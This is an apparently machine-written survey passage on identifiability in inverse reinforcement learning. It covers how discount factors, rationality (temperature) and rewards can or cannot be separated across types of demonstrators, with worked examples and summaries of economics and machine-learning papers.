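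Knowing one type's discount factor exactly is not enough to predict what a type with a different discount factor would do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that a reward inferred from one agent is generally too ambiguous to support such predictions. For example, the careful car owners' true and normalised rewards explain the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. For an owner with a discount factor of 0.5, however, the true rewards predict service rates of 59 per cent for sound cars and 79 per cent for worn ones, while the normalised rewards predict 63 and 83 per cent.

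### Changes that affect only the future

Economists often try to measure patience by finding something that changes a person's future rewards but not their present one. A customer with a petrol station's loyalty card gets a prize after enough purchases. If a tank of petrol is worth the same whatever the balance on the card, only a customer who looks ahead will buy more often as the prize gets closer. Patients with Medicare drug insurance in the United States once paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then the full cost. A patient who looks ahead cuts spending before reaching the threshold.

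Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, turn this idea into an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects future payoffs but not present ones. Suppose that a person chooses between action 1 and a reference action 0, that action 0 has a reward of zero in every state, and that action 1 has the same reward in states $x$ and $y$. At temperature 1, the discount factor must then satisfy

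$$\log\frac{\pi(1 \mid x)}{\pi(0 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(1 \mid y)}{\pi(0 \mid y)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \Delta(s')\,v_\gamma(s'),$$

$$\Delta(s') = \big[f(s' \mid x,1)-f(s' \mid x,0)\big]-\big[f(s' \mid y,1)-f(s' \mid y,0)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the observed difference in behaviour between states $x$ and $y$. The sum on the right is how much more action 1 benefits the person's future in state $x$ than in state $y$. The values $v_\gamma$ come from the same linear equations as the car owners' normalised values, solved separately for each candidate $\gamma$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the only unknown.

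Abbring and Daljord show that such a restriction doesn't always determine the discount factor, though many applied economists have assumed it does. In an example with three states, the left-hand side is 0.04, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both solve the equation. The difference in future value is 0.12 at 0.34 and 0.04 at 0.95, so the person either gives little weight to a large difference or a lot of weight to a small one. The two solutions also imply different rewards for action 1 in those states, 0.08 and 0.28.

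Under a mild condition, the restriction does guarantee that the solutions for $\gamma$ are isolated, with only finitely many below any given level less than 1. The condition is that the person behaves differently in the two states, or that the action's effect on the future differs between the states even for someone who looks only one period ahead. The difference between the two sides of the equation is then a power series in $\gamma$ that is not zero everywhere, and its zeros cannot cluster at a value below 1.

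If taking the reference action for $\rho$ periods erases every effect of today's choice on the person's circumstances, the equation is a polynomial with at most $\rho$ solutions. Replacing a bus engine resets the mileage immediately, so $\rho = 1$ and there is at most one solution. But the restriction then requires a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable. In another of their examples, a firm decides each year whether to be in a market. Its choices can identify one discount factor if entry is costly, but if entry is free, the firm can ignore the future and its choices contain no information about its patience.

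A known final date also helps if rewards don't change over time. In the last period nobody has a future to consider, so choices reveal the rewards. Given those rewards, choices in the second-to-last period reveal the discount factor.

The data can also contradict an exclusion restriction. Suppose an observer of the car owners sets the reward of not servicing to zero and assumes that a service has the same reward for sound and worn cars. The car's state would then make no difference to the owners, so they would service both kinds at the same rate. The careful owners' rates of 60 and 80 per cent rule this out at any discount factor. In other cases, a false restriction fits the data perfectly and gives a wrong discount factor. The same can happen if the reference action's reward varies between states in a way the observer doesn't know.

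A second restriction usually reduces the number of possible discount factors. In one example, the first restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90 and the second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. Abbring and Daljord conjecture that this is typical, but sampling error makes the common solution hard to find. In a simulated sample from the same example, one restriction gave 0.16 and 0.91 and the other gave 0.25 and 0.68. The closest pair is 0.16 and 0.25, although the true value is 0.90. Abbring and Daljord recommend estimating the whole set of possible discount factors instead of a single value.

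After separating the policies in a mixture, the observer can apply the restriction to each type, even if the types differ in both reward and discount factor. But if the equation has two solutions for each of two types, four descriptions of the population remain possible.

### Several experts with one reward

A shared reward can take the place of an exclusion restriction. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study $K$ experts who have the same reward and unknown, different discount factors. The observer knows which demonstrations come from which expert, so there is no mixture to separate. The reward depends only on the state that the expert reaches. For every expert $k$, state and action,

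$$\lambda \log \pi_k(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\big[r(s') + \gamma_k v_k(s')\big] - v_k(s).$$

For any guess at the discount factors, these are $K|S||A|$ linear equations in $(K+1)|S|$ unknowns, which are the rewards and each expert's values. Yao and colleagues write them as $\Phi x = b$, where $x$ contains the unknowns and $b$ contains the logarithms of the policies. If adding $b$ as an extra column raises the rank of $\Phi$, no reward explains all the experts under that guess. If the rank stays the same and equals $(K+1)|S|-1$, exactly one reward explains them, up to a constant, but it may be wrong if the guess is wrong.

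Yao and colleagues tested every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01 on three small simulated problems, with three experts in each. In one, the experts start in the same state and choose between three routes with different rewards and chances of success. In the other two, they move around a grid and either choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away or risk falling off a cliff to reach a reward. In each problem, only the true discount factors passed the test.

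With two experts in the toy domain, every pair of unequal discount factors passed, and each pair had its own reward. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly. When Yao and colleagues used them to choose policies in random new environments, the policies lost more than half of the attainable value on average.

The result for three experts in the toy domain is weaker than it looks, because only the starting state offers a real choice. An expert's patience affects that choice through a single number, the discounted gain from leaving the starting state instead of staying there. The three policies contain only four independent numbers, too few to determine the six unknowns (three discount factors and three differences between rewards). Infinitely many sets of discount factors fit exactly. They form a surface through the true set, and a grid with steps of 0.01 is likely to miss the other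 points on it. Yao and colleagues' algorithm, which accepts approximate fits, returned 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 in this domain, when the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. It ranked the experts' patience correctly, as it did in the other two domains.

Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that experts with different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. Identification depends on the environment as well as the number of experts, and two experts can be enough.

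### Two experts in three places

Suppose delivery riders move between districts A, B and C. At each step, a rider either stays put or rides to the next district, from A to B, from B to C or from C to A. Every step that ends in C earns a reward of 1, and all other steps earn nothing. The temperature is 1.

| | Patient riders ($\gamma = 0.9$) | Impatient riders ($\gamma = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ride on from A | 67% | 59% |
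| Ride on from B | 70% | 72% |
| Ride on from C | 17% | 21% |

Let $g(s) = r(s) + \gamma v(s)$ be the total worth of reaching district $s$. The log-odds of riding on from A are $g(B) - g(A)$, so the choices determine the differences in $g$ even when the discount factor is unknown. They also determine the differences in $v$, because $v(s) = g(s) - \log \pi(\text{stay} \mid s)$. Since $r = g - \gamma v$, the only unknown left for each type is its discount factor.

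| | Patient riders | Impatient riders |
|---|---|---|
| $g(B)-g(A)$ | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| $v(B)-v(A)$ | 0.811 | 0.759 |
| $g(C)-g(B)$ | 0.848 | 0.954 |
| $v(C)-v(B)$ | −0.169 | −0.092 |

One type alone fits any discount factor. If the observer assumes 0.5 for the patient riders, for example, they appear to like B more than A by 0.32. But if both types have the same reward, the two versions of it must agree:

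$$0.730 - 0.811\gamma_1 = 0.379 - 0.759\gamma_2, \qquad 0.848 + 0.169\gamma_1 = 0.954 + 0.092\gamma_2.$$

The only solution is $\gamma_1 = 0.9$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.5$.

This works in any environment that meets two conditions. First, each type's choices must determine $g$ up to a constant, which requires the actions to lead to sufficiently different next states. The toy domain fails this condition because most of its states offer no real choice. Second, one type's values must not be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. With two states they always are, unless the first type values both states equally, so the environment needs at least three states. With more than three, the extra equations can be used to test whether the types share a reward.

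The estimates are sensitive to small errors in the policies, however. If the observer puts the patient riders' rate of leaving B at 71 per cent instead of 70, the same calculation gives discount factors of 0.31 and −0.12. An observer estimating the policies from a mixture would need a very large sample to avoid errors of this size.

Some fitting methods add a further error. Yao and colleagues show that maximising a discounted likelihood, a common objective in inverse reinforcement learning, can fail to reproduce the experts' policies when the discount factors are unknown. A smaller discount factor gives later decisions less weight in the objective. Since every decision lowers the likelihood, the method can improve its score by choosing a discount factor that is too low. A likelihood that weights every decision equally avoids this problem.

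### Are careful owners just patient?

The car owners' reward depends on their actions as well as on the state of the car, so the riders' method does not apply to them. The observer can still test whether careful owners are casual owners who look further ahead. If the types share a reward and a temperature, their log-odds of servicing can differ only because they value a service's future effects differently. A service raises the chance that the car is sound next month twice as much for a worn car as for a sound one, so the gap between the types' log-odds should be twice as large for worn cars. The actual gaps are 1.50 for sound cars and 2.23 for worn ones, so no pair of discount factors can explain both types with a shared reward and temperature.

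If the second gap had been exactly twice the first, every pair of unequal discount factors would have fit, each with a different reward. With only two states and rewards that may depend on the action, the observer can reject the hypothesis that the types differ only in patience, but cannot determine their discount factors.

### When both the reward and the horizon differ

Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case in which experts differ in both reward and horizon. Without further assumptions, the demonstrations don't determine each type's reward and horizon, because a change in a type's horizon can be offset by a change in its reward. Each additional type therefore adds at least one free parameter.

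In the rider example, the observer could recover the discount factors if they knew that each type's reward depends only on the district and that A and B are equally rewarding to every rider. Then $g(B)-g(A)$ equals $\gamma$ times $v(B)-v(A)$, so the discount factor is $0.730/0.811 = 0.9$ for the patient riders and $0.379/0.759 = 0.5$ for the impatient ones. This calculation still works if the two types value C differently. It also works if they have different temperatures, because the temperature multiplies both differences and cancels.

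This equation has only one solution because $g$ and $v$ do not depend on the candidate discount factor. In Abbring and Daljord's setting, the reward may depend on the action, and $v$ changes with each candidate. The riders' equation is also less sensitive to error. With the rate of 71 per cent, it gives a discount factor of 0.86 for the patient riders.

Recent work on related problems usually fixes some of the unknowns in advance. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers a different reward for each of many tasks, but its theory assumes the discount factors are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models pedestrians and motorway drivers, and lets the number of steps they look ahead vary with their situation. It learns one reward for everybody, keeps the discount factor at 0.99 and does not treat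 the learned reward as identified.

That paper also proves that looking a fixed number of steps ahead is not equivalent to having a lower discount factor. Someone who plans three steps ahead gives no weight to the fourth, whereas a positive discount factor gives some weight to every step. A discount factor is therefore the wrong model of that person's patience, even if it fits some of their choices.

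Patience may also take more than one number to describe. People with present bias discount all future periods by an extra factor, on top of ordinary discounting. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) shows that when decisions end on a known date, changes in choices over time identify both discount factors and the rewards, provided that people foresee their own bias. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) finds that exclusion restrictions usually identify the two factors too, but that precise estimates are hard to obtain. The most distinctive sign of present bias is that people reverse their earlier plans, and exclusion restrictions capture these reversals poorly.

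## Types that differ in rationality

So far the observer has usually known each type's temperature or set it to 1 for every type. But some people decide carefully and others in a hurry, so types may differ in how closely their choices follow their rewards. Recent work often keeps these assumptions anyway. For example, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the temperature as known, but notes that it may differ between experts or institutions and that a wrong value may distort the recovered reward.

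### Exchanging rationality for reward

Suppose a canteen sells curry, pasta and soup. Careful customers value them at 2, 1 and 0 and choose with temperature 1. Careless customers have the same values but choose with temperature 2. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of choosing one dish over another are the difference in value divided by the temperature. The log-odds of choosing curry and pasta over soup are therefore 2 and 1 for careful customers, and 1 and 0.5 for careless customers.

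| | Values | Temperature | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Careless | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Lukewarm | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Lukewarm customers care half as much about what they eat, and they order exactly as careless customers do. If the canteen has careful customers and one other type, three visits per customer are enough to find both types' shares and ordering habits, but no number of visits will show whether the other type is careless or lukewarm.

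The same exchange works when people plan ahead. Dividing the equations for the long-run value by $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda} = \frac{r(s,a)}{\lambda} + \gamma \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{V(s')}{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{V(s)}{\lambda} = \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

These are the equations of a person with reward $r/\lambda$ and temperature 1. The policy depends only on $Q/\lambda$, so it depends on the reward and the temperature only through their ratio. A change in reward can also offset a difference in patience, but the change needed varies with the environment, so watching people in a second environment can reveal the difference. Rescaling the reward to offset a difference in temperature doesn't involve the transition probabilities, so the same rescaling works in every environment.

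### Testing for a difference in rationality alone

Choices can't reveal a type's temperature, but they can sometimes show that two types differ in more than temperature. If two types of canteen customer have the same values, their log-odds must be proportional. Careful customers have log-odds of 2 and 1, so a type with log-odds of 1 and 0.8 can't be a careless version of them. That type likes pasta more, relative to curry and soup, than careful customers do. A change of temperature also never changes the dishes' order of popularity.

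Proportional log-odds are consistent with two types differing only in rationality but don't prove it, as the example of the lukewarm customers shows. The test needs at least three options. With only two, each type has a single log-odds, and if both types prefer the same option, these have the same sign and are always proportional.

The test depends on the softmax assumption. Suppose that some customers have the careful customers' values and temperature but pay attention only half the time, and otherwise choose a dish at random. They order curry 49.9 per cent of the time, pasta 28.9 per cent and soup 21.2 per cent. Their log-odds relative to soup are 0.86 for curry and 0.31 for pasta, which are not proportional to 2 and 1. An observer who trusted the test would wrongly conclude that these customers have different tastes from the careful ones.

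The test needs to be modified for people who plan ahead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a common model in which an expert values the future as if every later choice will be the best one. The long-run values are then the same at every temperature, so the log-odds of two types who share a reward are proportional across all states. In the model used for the car owners, the long-run value also reflects the noise in later choices, so it changes with the temperature. If careful owners kept their true rewards but had a temperature of 2, they would service sound cars 55 per cent of the time and worn ones 67 per cent. Their log-odds would fall from 0.405 to 0.216 for sound cars and from 1.386 to 0.719 for worn ones, which is a division by 1.88 and 1.93 instead of by 2.

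The observer can still recover the ratio of the temperatures if the two types share a reward. Let $\rho$ be the first type's temperature divided by the second's. In each state, $\rho$ times the first type's log-odds minus the second type's must equal a difference in how much the types value the future effect of a service. As before, that difference is twice as large for a worn car as for a sound one, so

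$$1.386\rho - 0.719 = 2\,(0.405\rho - 0.216),$$

which gives $\rho = 0.5$ up to rounding.

The actual careful and casual owners fail this test. If they differed only in temperature, their log-odds would imply that the careful owners' temperature is 2.35 times as high as the casual owners', but the long-run values that follow from this ratio contradict the reward formula. So the two types can't differ only in temperature, just as they can't differ only in patience.

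In general there are $|S||A|$ equations and $|S|+1$ unknowns, which are the ratio of temperatures and a difference in value for each state. That leaves $|S|(|A|-1)-1$ equations for testing whether the types share a reward. There is one such equation for the three dishes, one for the car owners and none for a single question with two answers.

### Scale and taste in travel choices

Economists who study transport and consumer choice have argued about this exchange for years. They call the inverse of the temperature the "scale" and use "tastes" for the weights people put on features such as time and cost. The choices of a person with scale $\alpha$ and tastes $\beta$ depend only on the product $\alpha\beta$.

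In *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010), Greene and Hensher fit a generalised multinomial logit, which multiplies a random scale by a set of random tastes for each person. They interpret the fitted model as measuring variation in scale and variation in tastes separately. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose reply that the two can't be separated. A model in which tastes vary and may be correlated already includes variation in scale, because a careless person is someone whose tastes are all small at once. Adding a random scale only changes the shape of the distribution the model can fit.

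Hess and Rose tested this on a Danish survey from 2004. The survey gave 2,197 people up to eight choices each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost, for 17,020 choices in all. The table gives the log-likelihood of four fitted models, where higher (less negative) values mean a better fit. In all four, a person's sensitivities to time and cost can be correlated.

| Shape assumed for tastes | Tastes vary | Tastes and scale vary |
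|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal | −9,327 | −9,324 |

With normally distributed tastes (first row), a random scale improves the fit by 307 units for one extra parameter. At least part of this gain came from a better-shaped distribution, though earlier studies would have taken it as evidence that people differ in scale. A normal distribution implies that many people prefer slower and more expensive routes. A lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal, avoids this by keeping every sensitivity on the correct side of zero. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the two models in the second row are the same model, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining difference to simulation error.

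The claims continued after 2012. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, list about a dozen statements from papers and reviewers that they consider mistaken. In their example, households choosing appliances respond to both rebates and cheap loans. Scale differences and a general liking for incentives both push the correlation between the two responses up, while a dislike of borrowing pushes it down. An estimated correlation of 0.3 is the net result of all three, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

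Hess and Train's argument also covers models with a finite number of types. Some researchers fit a mixture of taste types and then split each type into careful and careless members. According to Hess and Train, this only adds types of a restricted form, and a mixture with the same total number of unrestricted types would fit at least as well. An observer can check whether the recovered types come in proportional pairs, but Hess and Train say such pairs would show only that the data don't reject differences in scale as the explanation. They cite a 2013 study by Keane and Wasi, who compared models on ten datasets and found that different restrictions suited different datasets.

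Ratios of tastes avoid this problem because the scale cancels. The Danish data can therefore show how much money a person would give up to save an hour, but not how strongly they care about either.

### When the way of planning is unknown

The ambiguity between reward and rationality is much worse if the observer doesn't assume the softmax rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and for any reward there is a planner that produces that policy, so every reward is compatible with what the observer sees.

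A customer who always orders curry might like curry and pick the best dish, hate curry and pick the worst dish, or have no preferences and order by rote. Watching the same customer in more environments doesn't rule out any of these explanations, since each can be extended to cover the new environments. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whatever a learner does, if it knows only the policy, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

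Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify a person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. A short program can apply a planner to its reward to get the policy, so no pair that yields the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Another short program can turn the policy into a planner that ignores the reward and always follows the policy. This explanation, which attributes no preferences to the person, is therefore within a fixed number of bits of the simplest one. So is the explanation in which the person chooses greedily and gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do.

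They then argue that the account most people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This step is a conjecture. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might work by spelling out their real goals and their real way of planning, and then the reasonable account would be about as short as any other. Even then, simplicity couldn't show whether a person is pursuing their goals or defeating them, because a program that minimises $-r$ is about as short as one that maximises $r$.

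The softmax model has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the temperature leaves their ratio unchanged. Only the assumption that temperatures are positive rules out the reversed pair. This assumption can fail in practice, for example when a rater mixes up two buttons and consistently marks the worse reply. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. Observations alone can't supply them, but people seem to share them, since they often agree about when someone is irrational.

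### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tested whether a few such assumptions would be enough. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

One approach to inferring a person's reward is to assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the opposite reward, so the approach also assumes either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. The observer then trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning, and searches for the reward that would make the network reproduce the person's choices.

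The demonstrators were simulated agents on a grid, with biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and a weakness for nearby rewards. Learning the planner sometimes gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned imprecisely, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. The experiments suggest that the assumptions are useful in principle but that the learning method was too weak to exploit them.

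A bias can even help the observer infer rewards, if the observer already understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes two rewards that lie beyond a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is. Noise can also help, because people who almost always choose their favourite reveal little about the other options. A canteen customer with the values 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.1 orders curry more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so the observer would need a very large number of orders to find out whether this customer prefers pasta to soup.

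### Finding a common yardstick

Knowing the reward in one task is enough to resolve the ambiguity in the canteen example. Suppose a pound is worth 1 to every customer, and the canteen takes a pound off the price of pasta. Pasta's share rises from 31 to 42 per cent among careless customers and from 31 to 55 per cent among lukewarm ones. The log-odds of pasta against soup increase by $1/\lambda$, which is 0.5 for the careless type and 1 for the lukewarm type, so the size of the increase identifies each type's temperature $\lambda$.

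This requires a pound to be worth the same to both types. If lukewarm customers were also richer and valued a pound at 0.5, they would respond to the discount exactly as careless customers do.

| What the observer knows | What choices then reveal about temperature |
|---|---|
| Two types share a reward | The ratio of their temperatures |
| One difference in reward is equal for both types | The ratio of their temperatures, and their other rewards on a common scale |
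| The size of that difference | Both temperatures |
| A person's reward stays the same while conditions change | The ratio of that person's temperatures in the two conditions |

The second and third rows describe the discount. The last row covers studies that observe the same people with and without help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from one set of demonstrations and then asks for more, directing the person's attention to features that the first set left unclear. The model gives each set its own rationality parameter for each feature, but assumes the same reward for both. A feature that seemed unimportant at first may then turn out to be one the person had overlooked.

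Cai and Li use a similar yardstick for people who compare replies from language models. Answers alone can't separate attention from preference, as in their example of the annotator who is attentive 20 per cent of the time. They therefore take the two replies from different models and assume that they know how often an attentive user would prefer the stronger model. They suggest estimating this rate from a few tens of comparisons by engineers or language experts. A user who chooses the stronger model less often than this counts as less attentive.

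For surveys, Hess and Rose similarly suggest using separate measurements that bear on the scale, such as how engaged a respondent is, or relating the scale to observable circumstances. But they warn that a variable meant to explain scale may also pick up differences in taste.

### Experts of unequal skill with one goal

When experts are known to share a reward, the mistakes of the less skilled ones can be informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers racing drivers who range from amateurs to professionals. One expert is optimal, and for every other expert the observer knows an upper limit $\xi$ on the value that expert loses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model has no softmax rule, so this limit replaces the temperature as the measure of skill.

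Suppose the optimal driver always takes one line through a corner and a weaker driver always takes another, and nothing else differs. The optimal driver's choice shows only that the first line is at least as good, so the gap in reward could be anything from 0 to 1. If we also know that the weaker driver loses at most 0.2, the gap is at most 0.2. Poiani and colleagues show that a weaker expert narrows the range only if they sometimes take actions that the optimal expert avoids and the limit on their loss is low enough.

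The limits restrict only how bad the avoided actions can be, not the free function of the state that makes a single expert's reward ambiguous. They also never rule out a gap of zero, so a reward that makes the two lines equally good is always possible.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on their loss, and the observer keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can therefore never enlarge the set of rewards. It is certain to shrink the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state–action pairs that nobody visited before and has a low enough limit. With rewards scaled to sum to 1 over all state–action pairs, as in the paper, a demonstrator who spends 10 per cent of their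 time on new pairs needs a limit below 0.005 for this guarantee if the earlier ones visited 20 pairs.

The truly optimal policy is close to optimal under the remaining rewards if either of two conditions holds. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and the declared limits on their loss are low. The second is that for every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator whose real loss is close to the declared limit and whose loss under the wrong reward would exceed it. This condition can hold even if no demonstrator is near-optimal.

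Kim and colleagues also examine the more common approach of fitting one reward by maximum likelihood, with each demonstrator's temperature set from the declared limits. They construct datasets on which their method can be made as accurate as desired, while the likelihood fit always selects a reward whose optimal policy falls well short. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their habitual mistakes.

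The declared limits are assumptions about the reward. They are expressed in units of reward, so they provide the scale that choices lack. If someone declares a loss of at most 0.2 for the weaker driver and the real loss is 0.5, the observer rules out the true reward. Both papers also assume that the observer knows which demonstrations come from which expert. In a mixture, the observer would first have to separate the types and then match each limit to a type.

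### Choosing questions that reveal carelessness

The observer can sometimes design the choice so that careless people's choices reveal that they are careless. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, study pooled choices from several types when the observer knows which options each type might choose. They look for a matching, which assigns each type a different option that it sometimes chooses.

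In one example, the types rank the options alike and differ only in how many they notice. Suppose everyone prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup. Customers who notice all three dishes always order curry. Those who notice two order curry or pasta but never soup, because the other dish they notice is always better. Those who notice only one may order anything. The only way to match each group with a different dish it might order is to assign curry to the first group, pasta to the second and soup to the third.

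Kops and colleagues prove that the types' choice probabilities almost always differ enough to solve for the shares if a matching exists, and always do if there is only one matching. Suppose that customers are equally likely to notice any combination of dishes of the same size, and that 60 per cent of the canteen's sales are curry, 25 per cent pasta and 15 per cent soup. Only customers who notice one dish buy soup, and it makes up a third of their orders, so they are 45 per cent of customers. The same reasoning gives 30 per cent for those who notice two dishes and 25 per cent for those who notice all three.

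Solving for the shares takes each type's choice probabilities as well as the pattern of possible and impossible choices, though Kops and colleagues present this result as needing only the pattern. A canteen where every customer notices only one dish would have the same sales if they noticed curry 60 per cent of the time, pasta 25 per cent and soup 15 per cent. So one anonymous order per person reveals the shares only if the analyst already knows how each type behaves.

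With three orders per person, the analyst can recover the shares and the probabilities, apart from exceptional cases. The orders must be independent given the type, but the menus may differ. For two types, each of the three menus must allow a matching. For three types, it is enough that two menus allow a matching of all three types and the third allows a matching of every pair. If two types always choose the same dish from a menu, orders from that menu give no information about their relative shares.

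Choices that some types never make also help to identify which type is which. The customers who sometimes order soup must be those who notice only one dish. Offering the same curry at two prices would work similarly, since only customers who aren't paying attention would choose the more expensive one. Under the softmax rule, though, every type sometimes chooses every option, so this method doesn't work.

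Kops and colleagues also consider types whose choices depend on a random circumstance, such as which dishes are displayed at eye level. If all types choose differently in at least one circumstance, the shares are identifiable in almost every case, whatever other circumstances are added. An exception occurs when two types choose opposite dishes in each of two equally common circumstances, and each type switches dishes between them. Both types then order each dish half the time, so their shares can't be inferred from the pooled orders.

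### Mistaking carelessness for a goal, and a goal for carelessness

If a learner serves one person and the available options stay the same, it doesn't matter whether that person is careless or lukewarm, because both types rank curry first and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The distinction matters when the learner weighs one person against another or predicts how people will respond to a change.

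In the uneven population of raters, the average reward difference is 0.046 in favour of A if everybody has a temperature of 1. If the 60 per cent who lean towards B are instead careless, with a temperature of 2, their true reward difference is −1.69 rather than −0.85, and the average becomes 0.46 in favour of B. A learner that mistakes their carelessness for weak preferences gives them half the weight they should have and releases A instead of B. In the canteen, the same mistake would lead the manager to expect a discount to raise pasta's share to 55 per cent when it would reach only 42 per cent.

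A learner can also mistake differences in taste for differences in carelessness. In the Danish survey, a model that gives all travellers the same tastes and scale puts the value of an hour's travel time at 37.91 kroner. When Hess and Rose let scale, but not taste, vary between people, the fit improved greatly but the estimate dropped to 8.65 kroner. The model could represent differences between travellers only as differences in how noisy their choices were, which distorted the trade-off it assigned to all of them.

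Filtering out careless people carries a similar risk. Cai and Li's method estimates how attentive each user is and trains only on labels from attentive users. In the version they analyse, they assume that all users prefer the stronger model at the same rate when paying attention. An attentive user who likes the two models equally would choose each half the time, like someone who clicks at random, and the filter would remove both users.
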